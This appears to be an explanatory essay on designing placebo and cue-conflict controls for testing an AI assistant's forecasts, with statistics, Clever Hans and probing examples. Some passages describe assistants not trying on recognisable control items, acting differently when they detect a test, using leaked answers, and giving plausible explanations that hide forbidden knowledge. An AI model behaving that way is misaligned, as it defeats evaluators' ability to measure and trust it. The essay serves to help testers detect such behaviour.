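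Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 test items, including one where the sentence to judge was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original context had her walking an ox through a green field, which contradicted the sentence, and a simple model could guess this without reading the context. They changed the context so that the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, which made the sentence true. A basic model that used only words and short phrases got 16% of the edited items right in one dataset and 24% in the other, so simple word cues can't explain why the model under study usually succeeded. They concluded that a model might be ignoring the context when a shortcut is available, but that the shortcut's existence doesn't prove it.

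The same holds for newer models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from multiple-choice exams without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% right on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggested that they sometimes used shallow cues. For example, a model picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. The reasoning also suggested that models more often used knowledge the exam was meant to test, for instance by working out what the question must have been. When models tried this on the school questions, their guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.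 Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though in this study it passed three standard checks.

In the booking test, the 80 strikes where detail points the wrong way would help show whether the assistant follows detail. The cue-following assistant would get about 16 of them right, and a forecaster who ignored detail would get about 54.

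## How much a chance-level result can rule out

A leak in the test software could affect both the strikes and the coin flips, so the assistant's chance-level score on the flips, with 202 fitting bookings, is evidence against a leak. That evidence is stronger with more flips, because when there are few flips, a small leak can change the score by less than luck does.

### What 400 flips can detect

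The standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves a score. For *n* flips of a fair coin, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*), or 2.5 percentage points for 400 flips. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, on either side of the observed score. For an observed score of 50.5%, the interval runs from 45.6% to 55.4%.

If a share *L* of the results leaks, and the assistant uses those and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.5 + *L*/2. This reaches 55.4% when *L* is 10.8%, so the interval does not rule out an assistant that reads about 43 of the 400 results.

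Suppose the tester looks for a fault whenever the number of fitting bookings differs from 200 by at least 20. A test with no fault would trigger this search about 5% of the time. A leak on 9% of the draws would produce 218 fits on average, so the tester would miss it more than half the time.

A chance-level score on 400 flips is more than enough to rule out a shared leak on 36% of items, the size needed to explain the whole 68%. A smaller leak could still have helped. If 10.8% of the strike outcomes leaked, the assistant would need to be right about only 64% of the other strikes to reach 68% overall. If it had scored just 55% on the strikes, the controls would be of little use, because they would miss about half the time a leak large enough to explain its entire lead over chance.

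The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. To plan for a leak on 10% of the draws, which means a true accuracy of 55%, a tester can use the method for proportions in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering handbook from the American standards agency:

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected. With 400 flips, the power to detect the same leak is only about 52%.

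These figures count separate draws, not messages. If the tester flipped 100 coins and described each one in four different ways, an assistant that booked the same way all four times would provide only 100 independent results, and the interval would be almost 10 points either side. Kaplan (2026) deals with this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions but treated each question, not each version, as the independent unit.

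Small leaks are a practical concern in forecasting tests. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* checked whether four leading models' forecasting scores changed abruptly at the date when their training data ended, as they might if the models remembered earlier outcomes. Compared with models from other companies, none of the four showed a significant jump at its own date. But these comparisons could reliably detect a jump only if it was at least 0.05 to 0.11 on a Brier scale, and in the experiment with planted documents, one document per question had improved scores by only about 0.01. The paper therefore treats a null result as a limit on how large a leak could be, not as proof that there is none. A comparison with archived forecasts by older models from the same family did find a significant jump of 0.078 for one of the four, GPT-5.5.

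### Making the tester show that any leak is small

The default assumption in an ordinary significance test is that there is no leak unless the data show one, so a small test is easy to pass. With only 20 flips, an assistant that knew 36% of the results would go undetected about two times in three.

*An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* (Hartman and Hidalgo, 2018) recommends reversing the usual presumption of no difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, presumes that the true difference is larger, and has to collect enough data to reject that presumption. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the tester would have to reject both an accuracy of 52% or more and an accuracy of 48% or less. Each of these one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that this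 is the same as requiring the entire 90% confidence interval to lie between 48% and 52%.

The 90% interval for 400 flips extends 4.1 points either side of the score, so no result could pass with a 2-point margin, not even exactly 200 fits. A pass becomes possible only at about 1,700 flips, and even then the score has to be almost exactly 50%. For a clean test to pass 80% of the time, the number of flips has to be

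*n* = [0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 5,350.

The 1.645 comes from the two 5% tests. The 1.282 allows a clean test a 10% chance of scoring too high by chance and a 10% chance of scoring too low, either of which would make it fail. *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (2018) gives the same rule for margins that are equal on both sides. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 instead of 1.282. For coin flips, that would give a sample size of about 3,860, but a clean test of that size would pass only about 60% of the time.

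| Margin either side of 50% | Largest leak within the margin | Flips for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% of items | 860 |
| 3 points | 6% of items | 2,380 |
| 2 points | 4% of items | 5,350 |
| 1 point | 2% of items | 21,400 |

The choice of margin determines what a pass means. Hartman and Hidalgo prefer researchers to set it from knowledge of their subject. When a study has a main effect, they suggest using the size of that effect, since only a larger imbalance could explain all of it. In the booking test this would be 18 points, the assistant's lead over chance on the strikes, and 400 flips pass easily. Their default for researchers who have no better basis for a margin, 0.36 standard deviations, also happens to be 18 points here. But such a pass shows only that a leak doesn't explain the whole lead. To claim that the 68% is not inflated, a tester needs a much narrower margin.

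Hartman and Hidalgo also recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data would support, which doesn't depend on the researcher's choice. For 202 fits out of 400, this margin is 4.6 points, equivalent to a leak on about 9% of the draws. Readers can then decide whether that is small enough.

Few people state a margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, a version that needs fewer computing resources, performed as well as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. *Seeking evidence of absence* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) shows that equivalence tests also often lack the power to rule out problems large enough to matter, and suggests analysing how sensitive the conclusion is to such problems. The calculation that reduced the assistant's 68% to 64% is a simple example of this kind of analysis.

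### How far a pass should shift belief

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to express what a passed test is worth:

odds of "no leak" after a pass = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − power).

With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. If a tester initially thought a leak on 10% of the items was as likely as no leak, a chance-level score would raise the probability of no leak to 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or 83%. For a leak of that size, 80% power requires about 780 flips. With the 400 flips in the booking test, the multiplier depends on which explanation the tester is considering.

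| Rival explanation | Chance of passing with 400 flips | Multiplier from a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A shared leak that would give 68% | Less than one in a million | Over 900,000 |
| A shared leak on 10% of items | 48% | About 2 |
| A cue found only in the strike messages | 95% | 1 |

For the cue, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, and it stays at 1 however many flips the tester runs.

Reducing the score to a pass or a fail also discards information. Exactly 202 fits is about five times as likely if nothing leaked as if a leak raised the true accuracy to 55%, while exactly 218 fits is about five times as likely with the leak. Both scores pass, so the tester should report the score itself.

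Eggers and colleagues accept equivalence testing as a reasonable way to stop researchers from treating a weak test as strong support. But they point out that an imprecise test is not very informative whichever presumption it starts from.

### Errors that cancel, and leaks confined to a few items

All these calculations assume that no opposing error cancels the effect of a leak, but Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that this can happen. Suppose a file leaks the results of 80 of the 400 draws but swaps the train and the coach in 40 of them. An assistant that trusts the file will get 40 of the 80 right, and guessing the other 320 will add 160 on average. Its expected score is 200, exactly chance, even though a fifth of the results have leaked. If the file lists the strikes correctly, a leak of the same size will let the assistant get 240 of those right on average, or 60%.

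Extra flips make this worse, because they narrow the interval around 50% and make the control look more convincing.

Two models can have the same accuracy even when they get different items right. In Singh's data, a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons. In 128 of those, they got different items right, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

A leak that affects only part of the test can also be hidden in the overall score. In an early version of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after the extra training, although two of them had clearly shifted. Suppose the software in the booking test exposed the results of one batch of 40 draws. The expected total would be only 220, right at the alarm threshold, but the assistant would get all 40 draws in that batch right, which would happen by luck less than once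 in a trillion tries.

The tester should therefore score each batch separately as well as the whole test. The tester should also choose the batches in advance and allow for the number of comparisons, since among 20 clean batches one will probably look unusual at the 5% level.

### A significant score beside a non-significant one

Testers often compare the two scores by noting that one is significantly above chance and the other is not. This can suggest a difference that the data don't support. Suppose an assistant scores 56% on 400 strikes and 52.5% on 400 coin flips. The first score is 2.4 standard errors above 50%, which is significant at the 5% level if the strikes are independent. The second is only one standard error above. But the gap between them is 3.5 points, and its own standard error is

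√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 400 + 0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035,

also 3.5 points. Luck would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The original assistant doesn't have this problem, because its gap of 17.5 points is about five standard errors.

*Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (Gelman, 2026) discusses what to do with a control result that is neither clearly clean nor clearly bad. Economists usually ignore a placebo result that is not significant, while biomedical statisticians usually recommend subtracting it from the main estimate. In the example, ignoring the control leaves a lead of 6 points on the strikes, and subtracting it leaves 3.5.

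Gelman objects that subtracting the full control effect doubles the variance of the estimate, a serious drawback if the control effect is really zero. He supports Miha Gazvoda's proposal to subtract only part of it, using data from repeated experiments to decide how much. For the booking test, any such adjustment also assumes that whatever raised the control score had a similar effect on the strikes.

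### Controls that go unreported

A tester who hopes to show that an assistant can forecast has a reason to prefer clean controls. Suppose the first set of coin flips produces 440 fits out of 780, and the tester decides that something must have gone wrong, repeats the set and reports only the second score. If the test has 80% power to detect a leak on 10% of the draws, a test with such a leak has a 20% chance of passing once, but a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). A clean test will almost certainly pass at least once in three. A pass selected from three attempts therefore multiplies the odds that the test is clean by about 2, compared with 4.75 for a single attempt, and readers who see only the passing score can't tell which applies.

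Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs of selective reporting in 377 papers from 11 journals. They included only placebo tests where the researchers expected no effect and would treat a null result as support for their method. If every true placebo effect were zero and researchers reported every test, about 5% of the results should have been significant by chance, half of them in the same direction as the main finding.

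| Significant placebo results | Expected by luck | Average share per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the main finding | 2.5% | 1.29% |
| Opposite direction | 2.5% | 1.82% |
| Either direction | 5% | 3.10% |

The shortfall was clearest for significant results in the same direction, which are the most damaging to a paper. The 95% interval for their share was 0.86% to 1.73%, well below the 2.5% expected by chance. The shortfall in the opposite direction could have been luck. Dreber and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because some placebo effects were probably real and should have pushed the share of significant results above 5%. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported their method.

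Eggers and colleagues recommend registering placebo tests in advance. A tester using coin flips can easily do this by publishing the number of draws, the scoring rule and the definition of a failure before the first booking, and can then report every set.

### An assistant that does not try on coin flips

The calculations so far assume that the assistant uses every result it can reach. But it may recognise that a draw is random and book without searching, whereas before a strike it searches its files and the web. It would then find a leaked strike outcome but not a leaked coin flip, even if both were in the same folder.

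If the assistant uses a fraction *u* of the leaked results, its expected score on the controls is 0.5 + *uL*/2. Suppose 36% of all results leak (*L* = 0.36). On the strikes, the assistant uses every leaked result and scores 68%. On the coin flips, it uses only one in five and scores 53.6%, or about 214 fits, which passes. The control could therefore fail to detect a leak that explains the entire 68%.

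*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) shows how a model can learn to behave this way. Researchers trained a small language model on artificial questions, each marked as fixed or random. Fixed questions had one answer that the model could memorise, while random questions got a new random answer every time they appeared. When the prompt already contained the same question with an answer, the model used that answer for fixed questions, even if it was wrong, but its prediction didn't change for random ones. Ignoring the earlier answer to a random question made sense because it didn't help predict the next one, but a model that had learned to do this would also ignore the leaked result of a coin flip.

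The assistant may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Few travellers ask for a seat on whichever service a coin selects, so the control is easy to spot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe of internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones much better than chance in all six models studied. This doesn't show that the models acted on the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that when models do act on it, a test can overestimate or underestimate the property it is meant to measure.

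### Planting a leak to measure the test's power

A tester can find out how much of a leak the assistant would use by planting one. An item with a known leak that the test should detect is called a positive control. The tester adds, say, 100 coin-flip controls at random places among the others and puts their results where a real leak might occur, such as the shared database. The tester then scores the planted items separately.

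If the assistant gets 98 of the 100 planted items right, it is using about 96% of the leaked results, since 0.5 + 0.96/2 = 0.98. The clean score on the ordinary controls then limits any similar leak to about 11% of the draws, close to the original estimate. If it gets only 60 right, it is using about 20%. The ordinary controls limited *uL* to 10.8%, so *L* could be as high as 54%, and the 202 fits no longer rule out a leak large enough to explain the 68%. With 100 planted items the estimate is rough (60 right is consistent with using anywhere from 1% to 39% of the results), but a score that low is enough to show that the control can't be trusted.

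The planted results should be no easier to find than a real leak would be. If the assistant used a file called "answers" on the desktop, that would show only that it uses obvious leaks. Each suspected route also needs its own planted results, because an assistant that reads the database may never open the log files.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* includes a check of this kind. The researchers analysed their two specially trained models as if they didn't know which one had seen the outcomes, and the method found a jump of 0.052 in the model that had seen them and 0.012 in the one that hadn't. They also tested the method on programming problems that earlier models were known to have seen in training. For both models tested, the share of problems solved fell by about nine percentage points at the end of the model's own training data, with no significant drop at any other date tried.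 The comparisons with other companies' models found no jump in the four leading models. Because the method detected the known leaks, that result is stronger evidence against leaks in those models, but only leaks of a similar size.

The planted items also have to run under the same settings as the rest of the test. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. They looked worse only at 90%. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Similarly, the booking assistant might use a leak in a quick reply but not when it reasons at length, or the other way round. Testing a planted leak in one mode therefore doesn't establish the control's power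 in the other.

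## Controls that carry the same cues as the real events

A tester can plant a leak to check whether the controls would catch an assistant that reads results it should not see. A tester who suspects a cue in the wording can also plant that cue in the controls, or alter the strike messages so that the cue and the evidence point to different tickets. These designs work only if the assistant treats the cue as it does on real strikes and the tester measures something the cue can change.

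### Planting the cue on random outcomes

Suppose the tester writes 200 of the 400 coin-flip messages in the detailed style and 200 in the brief style, choosing the style at random. The cue-following assistant, which follows detail four times in five, still scores 50% on average. But it books the coach for about 160 of the detailed messages and only 40 of the brief ones, while an assistant that ignores detail books it about equally often for both. The tester should therefore measure the gap between the two coach rates, which is 60 percentage points for the cue-follower. Chance typically shifts this gap by about 5 points, so 400 items are plenty to detect a gap that large.

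A gap near zero limits how much detail can have helped on the strikes. If the bookings follow the style of the message on exactly half of the controls, the 95% interval runs up to about 55%. An assistant that followed detail 55% of the time and used nothing else would score

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53%

on the strikes, so detail could explain only about 3 of the 18 points by which the assistant beat chance.

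This calculation assumes that the assistant follows detail equally closely on the controls and on the strikes. *Role of placebo samples in observational studies* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assumption for placebo samples, which are groups of people whom the cause under study can't affect. One study of how minimum wages and tax credits affect deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide used college graduates as its placebo sample, because few of them hold minimum-wage jobs. If deaths among graduates also varied with the policy, something else would have to be responsible. Subtracting that variation from the main result would give the right answer only if the bias was exactly as large among graduates as among everyone else.

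Sending each message in both styles, in separate conversations, makes the comparison sharper. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar design for models that compare two pieces of writing. Each piece comes with a short note about its supposed source, and the model compares the pieces again after the notes are swapped, with everything else unchanged.

Some bookings will change between the two versions because the assistant's choices vary from run to run. The cue-follower would book different tickets for 68% of the pairs, but it would also do so for 32% of pairs if both messages were identical. The tester needs the 32% figure as a baseline. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a test of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, collects the data for a similar baseline by recording what models answer when neutral filler replaces the hint. It doesn't report how often they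 pick the hinted option in that condition, so some of the apparent deference could be ordinary switching between answers.

### Cues that work only on events that seem real

If the message says openly that a draw will decide which service runs, an assistant that treats detail as a sign of a strike may ignore planted detail such as a union's name, because it has no bearing on a coin flip. Finding no effect of detail on open draws is therefore weak evidence that detail doesn't affect the assistant's strike forecasts. An effect would be much stronger evidence that it does, because the assistant would have followed detail even where it couldn't help.

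The tester can avoid this problem by disguising the draw. The tester invents the disputes described in the messages and uses a fair draw to decide whether each strike goes ahead, but doesn't tell the assistant either fact. Expected accuracy is still 50% and the style is still random, but the assistant has good reason to treat each message as an ordinary request.

Models often recognise tests, so disguising one convincingly takes work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising an evaluation. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional handcrafted tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to make tests more realistic. Testers can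 use the instructions and tools of a real product, score each step for realism and rewrite the ones that fall short, or replay a record of real use and add the test question at the end. The booking tester could use the last method, taking a traveller's real conversation and changing only the final request.

Realistic wording isn't enough if the assistant can search the web, because it will find no trace of the invented union. The tester has to switch off search or write news pages for each dispute, and those pages can contain accidental cues.

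On a disguised draw, a stated probability of 70% doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, because the assistant can reasonably put the chance of a strike well above one half if the message mentions a rejected pay offer. The tester still needs open coin flips to check for overconfidence. Using both kinds also helps show whether the assistant follows detail only when it thinks the event is real. If it does, the gap between the coach rates will be wide on the disguised draws and close to zero on the open ones.

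### Strikes where the cue points the wrong way

The 400 strikes already contain a test for cue-following. Detail suggests the correct outcome on 320 of them and the wrong one on the other 80, which are called cue-conflict items. Scoring the two groups separately can distinguish two assistants with the same total score.

| | 320 strikes where detail fits | 80 strikes where it does not | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
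| Cue-follower | 256 (80%) | 16 (20%) | 272 (68%) |
| Forecaster who ignores detail | About 218 (68%) | About 54 (68%) | 272 (68%) |

The average of the two percentages, with each group weighted equally, is the score to expect if detail fitted the outcome only half the time. The cue-follower averages (80 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50%, and the forecaster averages 68%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The split therefore rules out detail as the explanation for a score like the forecaster's.

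Partial reliance on a cue is harder to detect. Suppose the assistant follows detail like the cue-follower on a random quarter of the strikes and forecasts the rest. It should get about 227 of the 320 right (71%) and 45 of the 80 conflict items (56%). The 15-point gap is only about two and a half standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would miss it roughly three times in ten. A stronger cue also leaves fewer conflict items. If detail fitted 95% of the strikes, there would be only 20, and a score of 68% on them would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

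The 80 strikes also aren't a random sample, because they were selected partly by outcome. If unions that give full details usually go through with their strikes, the 80 will include strikes called off at the last minute and walkouts that few people expected. Any forecaster would find these harder. One who got 232 of the 320 right (72.5%) and 40 of the 80 (50%) would also total 272, without considering the style of the message. A lower score on the conflict items is therefore a reason to suspect cue-following, but not proof of it. As with batches of coin flips, the tester should choose in advance both the cue and the rule for deciding which messages count as detailed.

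Researchers who work with images can avoid the selection problem by making their own conflict items. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) combines an object from one class with a texture from another. It records separately how often a classifier names the object and how often it names the texture, because with many classes the classifier may name neither. With only two tickets, every wrong booking on a conflict item matches the detail cue, so an assistant that guesses will seem to follow that cue half the time. The image tests also include pictures with only the texture weakened and others with only the object weakened.

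### Changing the cue and keeping the evidence

A tester can edit the strike messages in the same two ways. Each change should affect the cue-follower and the forecaster differently, assuming the forecaster guesses when it has no evidence.

| Version of the 400 strike messages | Cue-follower | Forecaster who ignores detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 68% |
| Every message rewritten in the detailed style | 50% | 68% |
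| Detailed messages made brief, and brief ones detailed | 32% | 68% |
| Style kept, evidence about the dispute removed | 68% | 50% |

Because the same strikes appear in every version, no group is harder than another. However, an edit may change more than the tester intended. For example, adding the union's name to a brief message gives the assistant something to search for, and it may find real evidence. A forecaster would then also do better with detailed messages. The tester can prevent this by supplying the same news articles with both versions and turning off search.

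The tester needs the last row as well as the first three, because an assistant could pass the style tests by ignoring everything. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests a method that trains models to give the same answer with and without a cue. Models answer 400 questions, first without a cue and then with one that suggests either the right answer or a wrong one. The paper measures how often a model follows helpful cues only on questions it got wrong without a cue, and how often it follows harmful cues only on questions it got right. It reports that the training makes models follow cues less without making them better at telling which cues to follow. An assistant trained this way might stop reacting to a published strike timetable as well as to the tester's writing style.

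Reversing the evidence is a stronger test than removing it. The tester could change a rejected pay offer to an accepted one and see whether the assistant switches from the coach to the train. But nobody knows whether the strike would have gone ahead after an accepted offer, so the tester can check only whether the booking changes sensibly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by setting its questions in simulated worlds. The tester can alter a saved game, run both versions forward and score the forecasts for each version against its outcome.

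### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

The tests that exposed Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, are an early example of changing the cue and the evidence separately. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse numbered cards and asking him to tap each number with his hoof. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. In another test, two people each whispered a number to Hans and asked for the sum. He got 3 of 31 right when neither person knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they had told each other.

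These tests kept the problem the same and removed the questioner's knowledge of the answer. Pfungst alternated trials with and without that knowledge to rule out the horse's fatigue as the cause of the failures. To find out how Hans was getting the answer, he then fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials where he could see the questioner and 6% where he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort couldn't explain the difference.

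An earlier pair of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had looked round them. Hans got 72% of those right, compared with 24% of the 25 trials where he seemed not to have seen the questioner. Anyone who combined the two groups and counted them all as unseen would have found him right about 53% of the time and concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner. A tester who removes the union's name from a message but leaves it in an attached calendar entry could make the same mistake.

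A cue can also come from someone the tester has overlooked. Hans named the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner hadn't worked out. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers for those four.

Pfungst then supplied the cue without the problem. He had noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking and jerked their heads up when Hans reached the right number. When Pfungst lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not anyone had asked him anything. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 instead of 7. The cue that Hans had needed in the earlier trials was therefore also enough to produce an answer.

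### The same figures with a different date

In economic forecasting, the date is often the suspicious cue. A language model asked to forecast as if it were November 2008 may draw on training data about the recession that followed. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a study from Russia's central bank, kept the economic figures in the prompt and changed only the dates attached to them.

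Eliseev and Seleznev tested three models on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. In each prompt, they gave the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast of one of them a year ahead. They also told the model to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. One version of the prompt had the true date, and the other presented the same figures as current in February 2030. They collected 100 forecasts for each version. A model that obeyed the instruction should have given similar forecasts for both.

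All three models failed the test for all three variables, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The differences between forecasts under the true date and the 2030 date were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. Given the figures for November 2008 (growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%), the models gave lower forecasts under the true date, mostly because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. Under the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the true date because they identified the recovery from the pandemic.

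The written explanations did not reliably reveal this problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its 2008 forecasts with reasoning that sounded plausible and contained no forbidden knowledge. The problem became visible only when the model reached a different conclusion from the same figures with a different date.

In a second test, the models could use anything they knew up to the forecast date, as in a normal backtest. The forecasts again depended on the date, but this time there were two possible reasons. A model may remember what happened next, or it may just know more about the economy in 2008 than in 2030. Either would make a backtest a poor guide to how the model will forecast the future.

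A model might also react to the date for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed little. Some Qwen3 Instruct forecasts varied with the season, but large gaps remained in same-month comparisons. For a few forecasts based on figures from February 2025, the date alone mattered about as much as the supposed memory effect, so a failure on those forecasts would mean little.

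They treat a failed test as a serious warning about a model's backtest scores, but they don't take a pass as a guarantee that the scores are sound. A model could use later knowledge and still pass if that knowledge shifted both forecasts equally.

### Draws with something to learn

Biased draws can show whether an assistant uses evidence when there is some, which a fair draw can't. Suppose each message names one of several invented depots, and each depot has its own draw that favours one service with a probability of 60%, 75% or 90%. Half the draws favour the coach and half the train, so always booking the same ticket still scores 50%. The assistant isn't told the odds, but the message lists the depot's last 25 results.

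A control that makes the assistant work out the odds is closer to forecasting than one that states them, and it may also work better. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models tended to disregard a coin's stated bias but updated their predictions sensibly after seeing example flips.

| Chance of the favoured service | Best expected score from 25 past results | Knows the odds but books in proportion to them |
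|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The best strategy is to book whichever service ran more often in the past. At 60%, the past results favour the wrong service about 15% of the time, so the best expected score is 57%. The last column describes an assistant that knows the coach runs 75% of the time and books it 75% of the time, so it scores lower than it would by always booking the coach.

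If the assistant scores close to these figures, the test can detect the use of evidence and the assistant is trying. If it scores 50% on all three kinds of draw, its 50.5% on the fair coins is less reassuring, because it may not be trying on any item that looks like a draw. A score well above the best expected score means that information has leaked or something else has gone wrong. For example, an honest assistant would almost never reach 75% on 200 draws at 60%.

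*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to written cases. A model might have to predict from a short memo about a company's debts and customers whether the company will default within a year. The cases come from a simulation, so the exact probability of each outcome given the memo is known. The researchers make the cases less predictable by hiding more of the facts. Models use example memos with known results to learn how the facts relate to the outcomes.

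Known probabilities also allow a different kind of scoring. The tester can credit each booking with the chance that it would fit, regardless of what happened. On the 60% draws, an assistant that always books the favoured service earns 0.6 per booking. One that reads the leaked results fits every outcome, but it books the unfavoured service 40% of the time and earns only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

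Dai and colleagues point out that an agent that looks up the answers can get perfect accuracy on their test and still score below the best honest strategy when each prediction is scored this way.

A tester who wants probabilities as well as bookings should expect some of the probabilities to be too high or too low. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and asked for a prediction after each flip. The predictions for the three coins moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The tester couldn't detect the second error from bookings, because an assistant that puts the chance of a coach at 95% books the same ticket as one that correctly puts it at 75%. The smaller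 models' predictions could also change noticeably when all the flips came in one message, so the tester should present the evidence in the way the assistant normally receives it.

Success on these draws doesn't show that the assistant used evidence about the strikes. Counting past results is easier than judging a pay dispute, and an ability to learn from examples may not carry over between subjects. In *ProbabilityBench*, giving the commercial model Jev more examples improved its estimates of loan defaults and of whether journals would accept papers, but made little difference when it judged whether an AI worker had hidden a tag in a file name.

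### Control tasks for probes

The assistant's internal activity might contain a prediction that its bookings don't reflect. A tester could train a probe on the activations from some of the strikes and check whether it can identify which of the others went ahead. But a probe can also exploit cues, and it can learn things during its own training that reveal little about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control for this second problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be label 12. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its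 label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were almost equally good at the real task, but the neural network was also very good at memorising arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by their grammar.

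Each word's label is random, as in a coin-flip control, but it stays the same whenever the word appears. The suspected shortcut, recognizing words, can therefore raise the score on the control too. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new label each time, no probe could have predicted the labels and every probe would have passed.

Critics questioned what the difference measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe should extract as much information as possible, and that there is no reason to prefer one that is bad at memorising, since people learn words partly by memorising them. They also thought the control task unnatural, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control. They proposed leaving the labels alone and instead stripping the activations of everything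 except the word's identity, then measuring how much information is lost. By this method, the language model BERT improved on a simple representation of each word in only five of 11 languages when the task was identifying parts of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested the assumption that success on the random labels depends only on the probe. A neural-network probe predicted 69.6% of the labels correctly from the activations of the language model GPT-2, but 45.7% when GPT-2's learned parameters were replaced with random ones. The score therefore also depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the model's activations. That makes selectivity a doubtful way to rank probes, but the random labels can still show how accurate a probe can be by using a particular shortcut.

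Mehrafarin and Konstas designed the control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) around one suspected shortcut. They took activations from different points in a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a second run, where the model had to answer at once. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations alone which insertions would lead to the right answer.

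Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. To measure this effect, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the success labels separately at each position. Every position kept its success rate, but the labels no longer matched the individual activations. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could score well only by using position.

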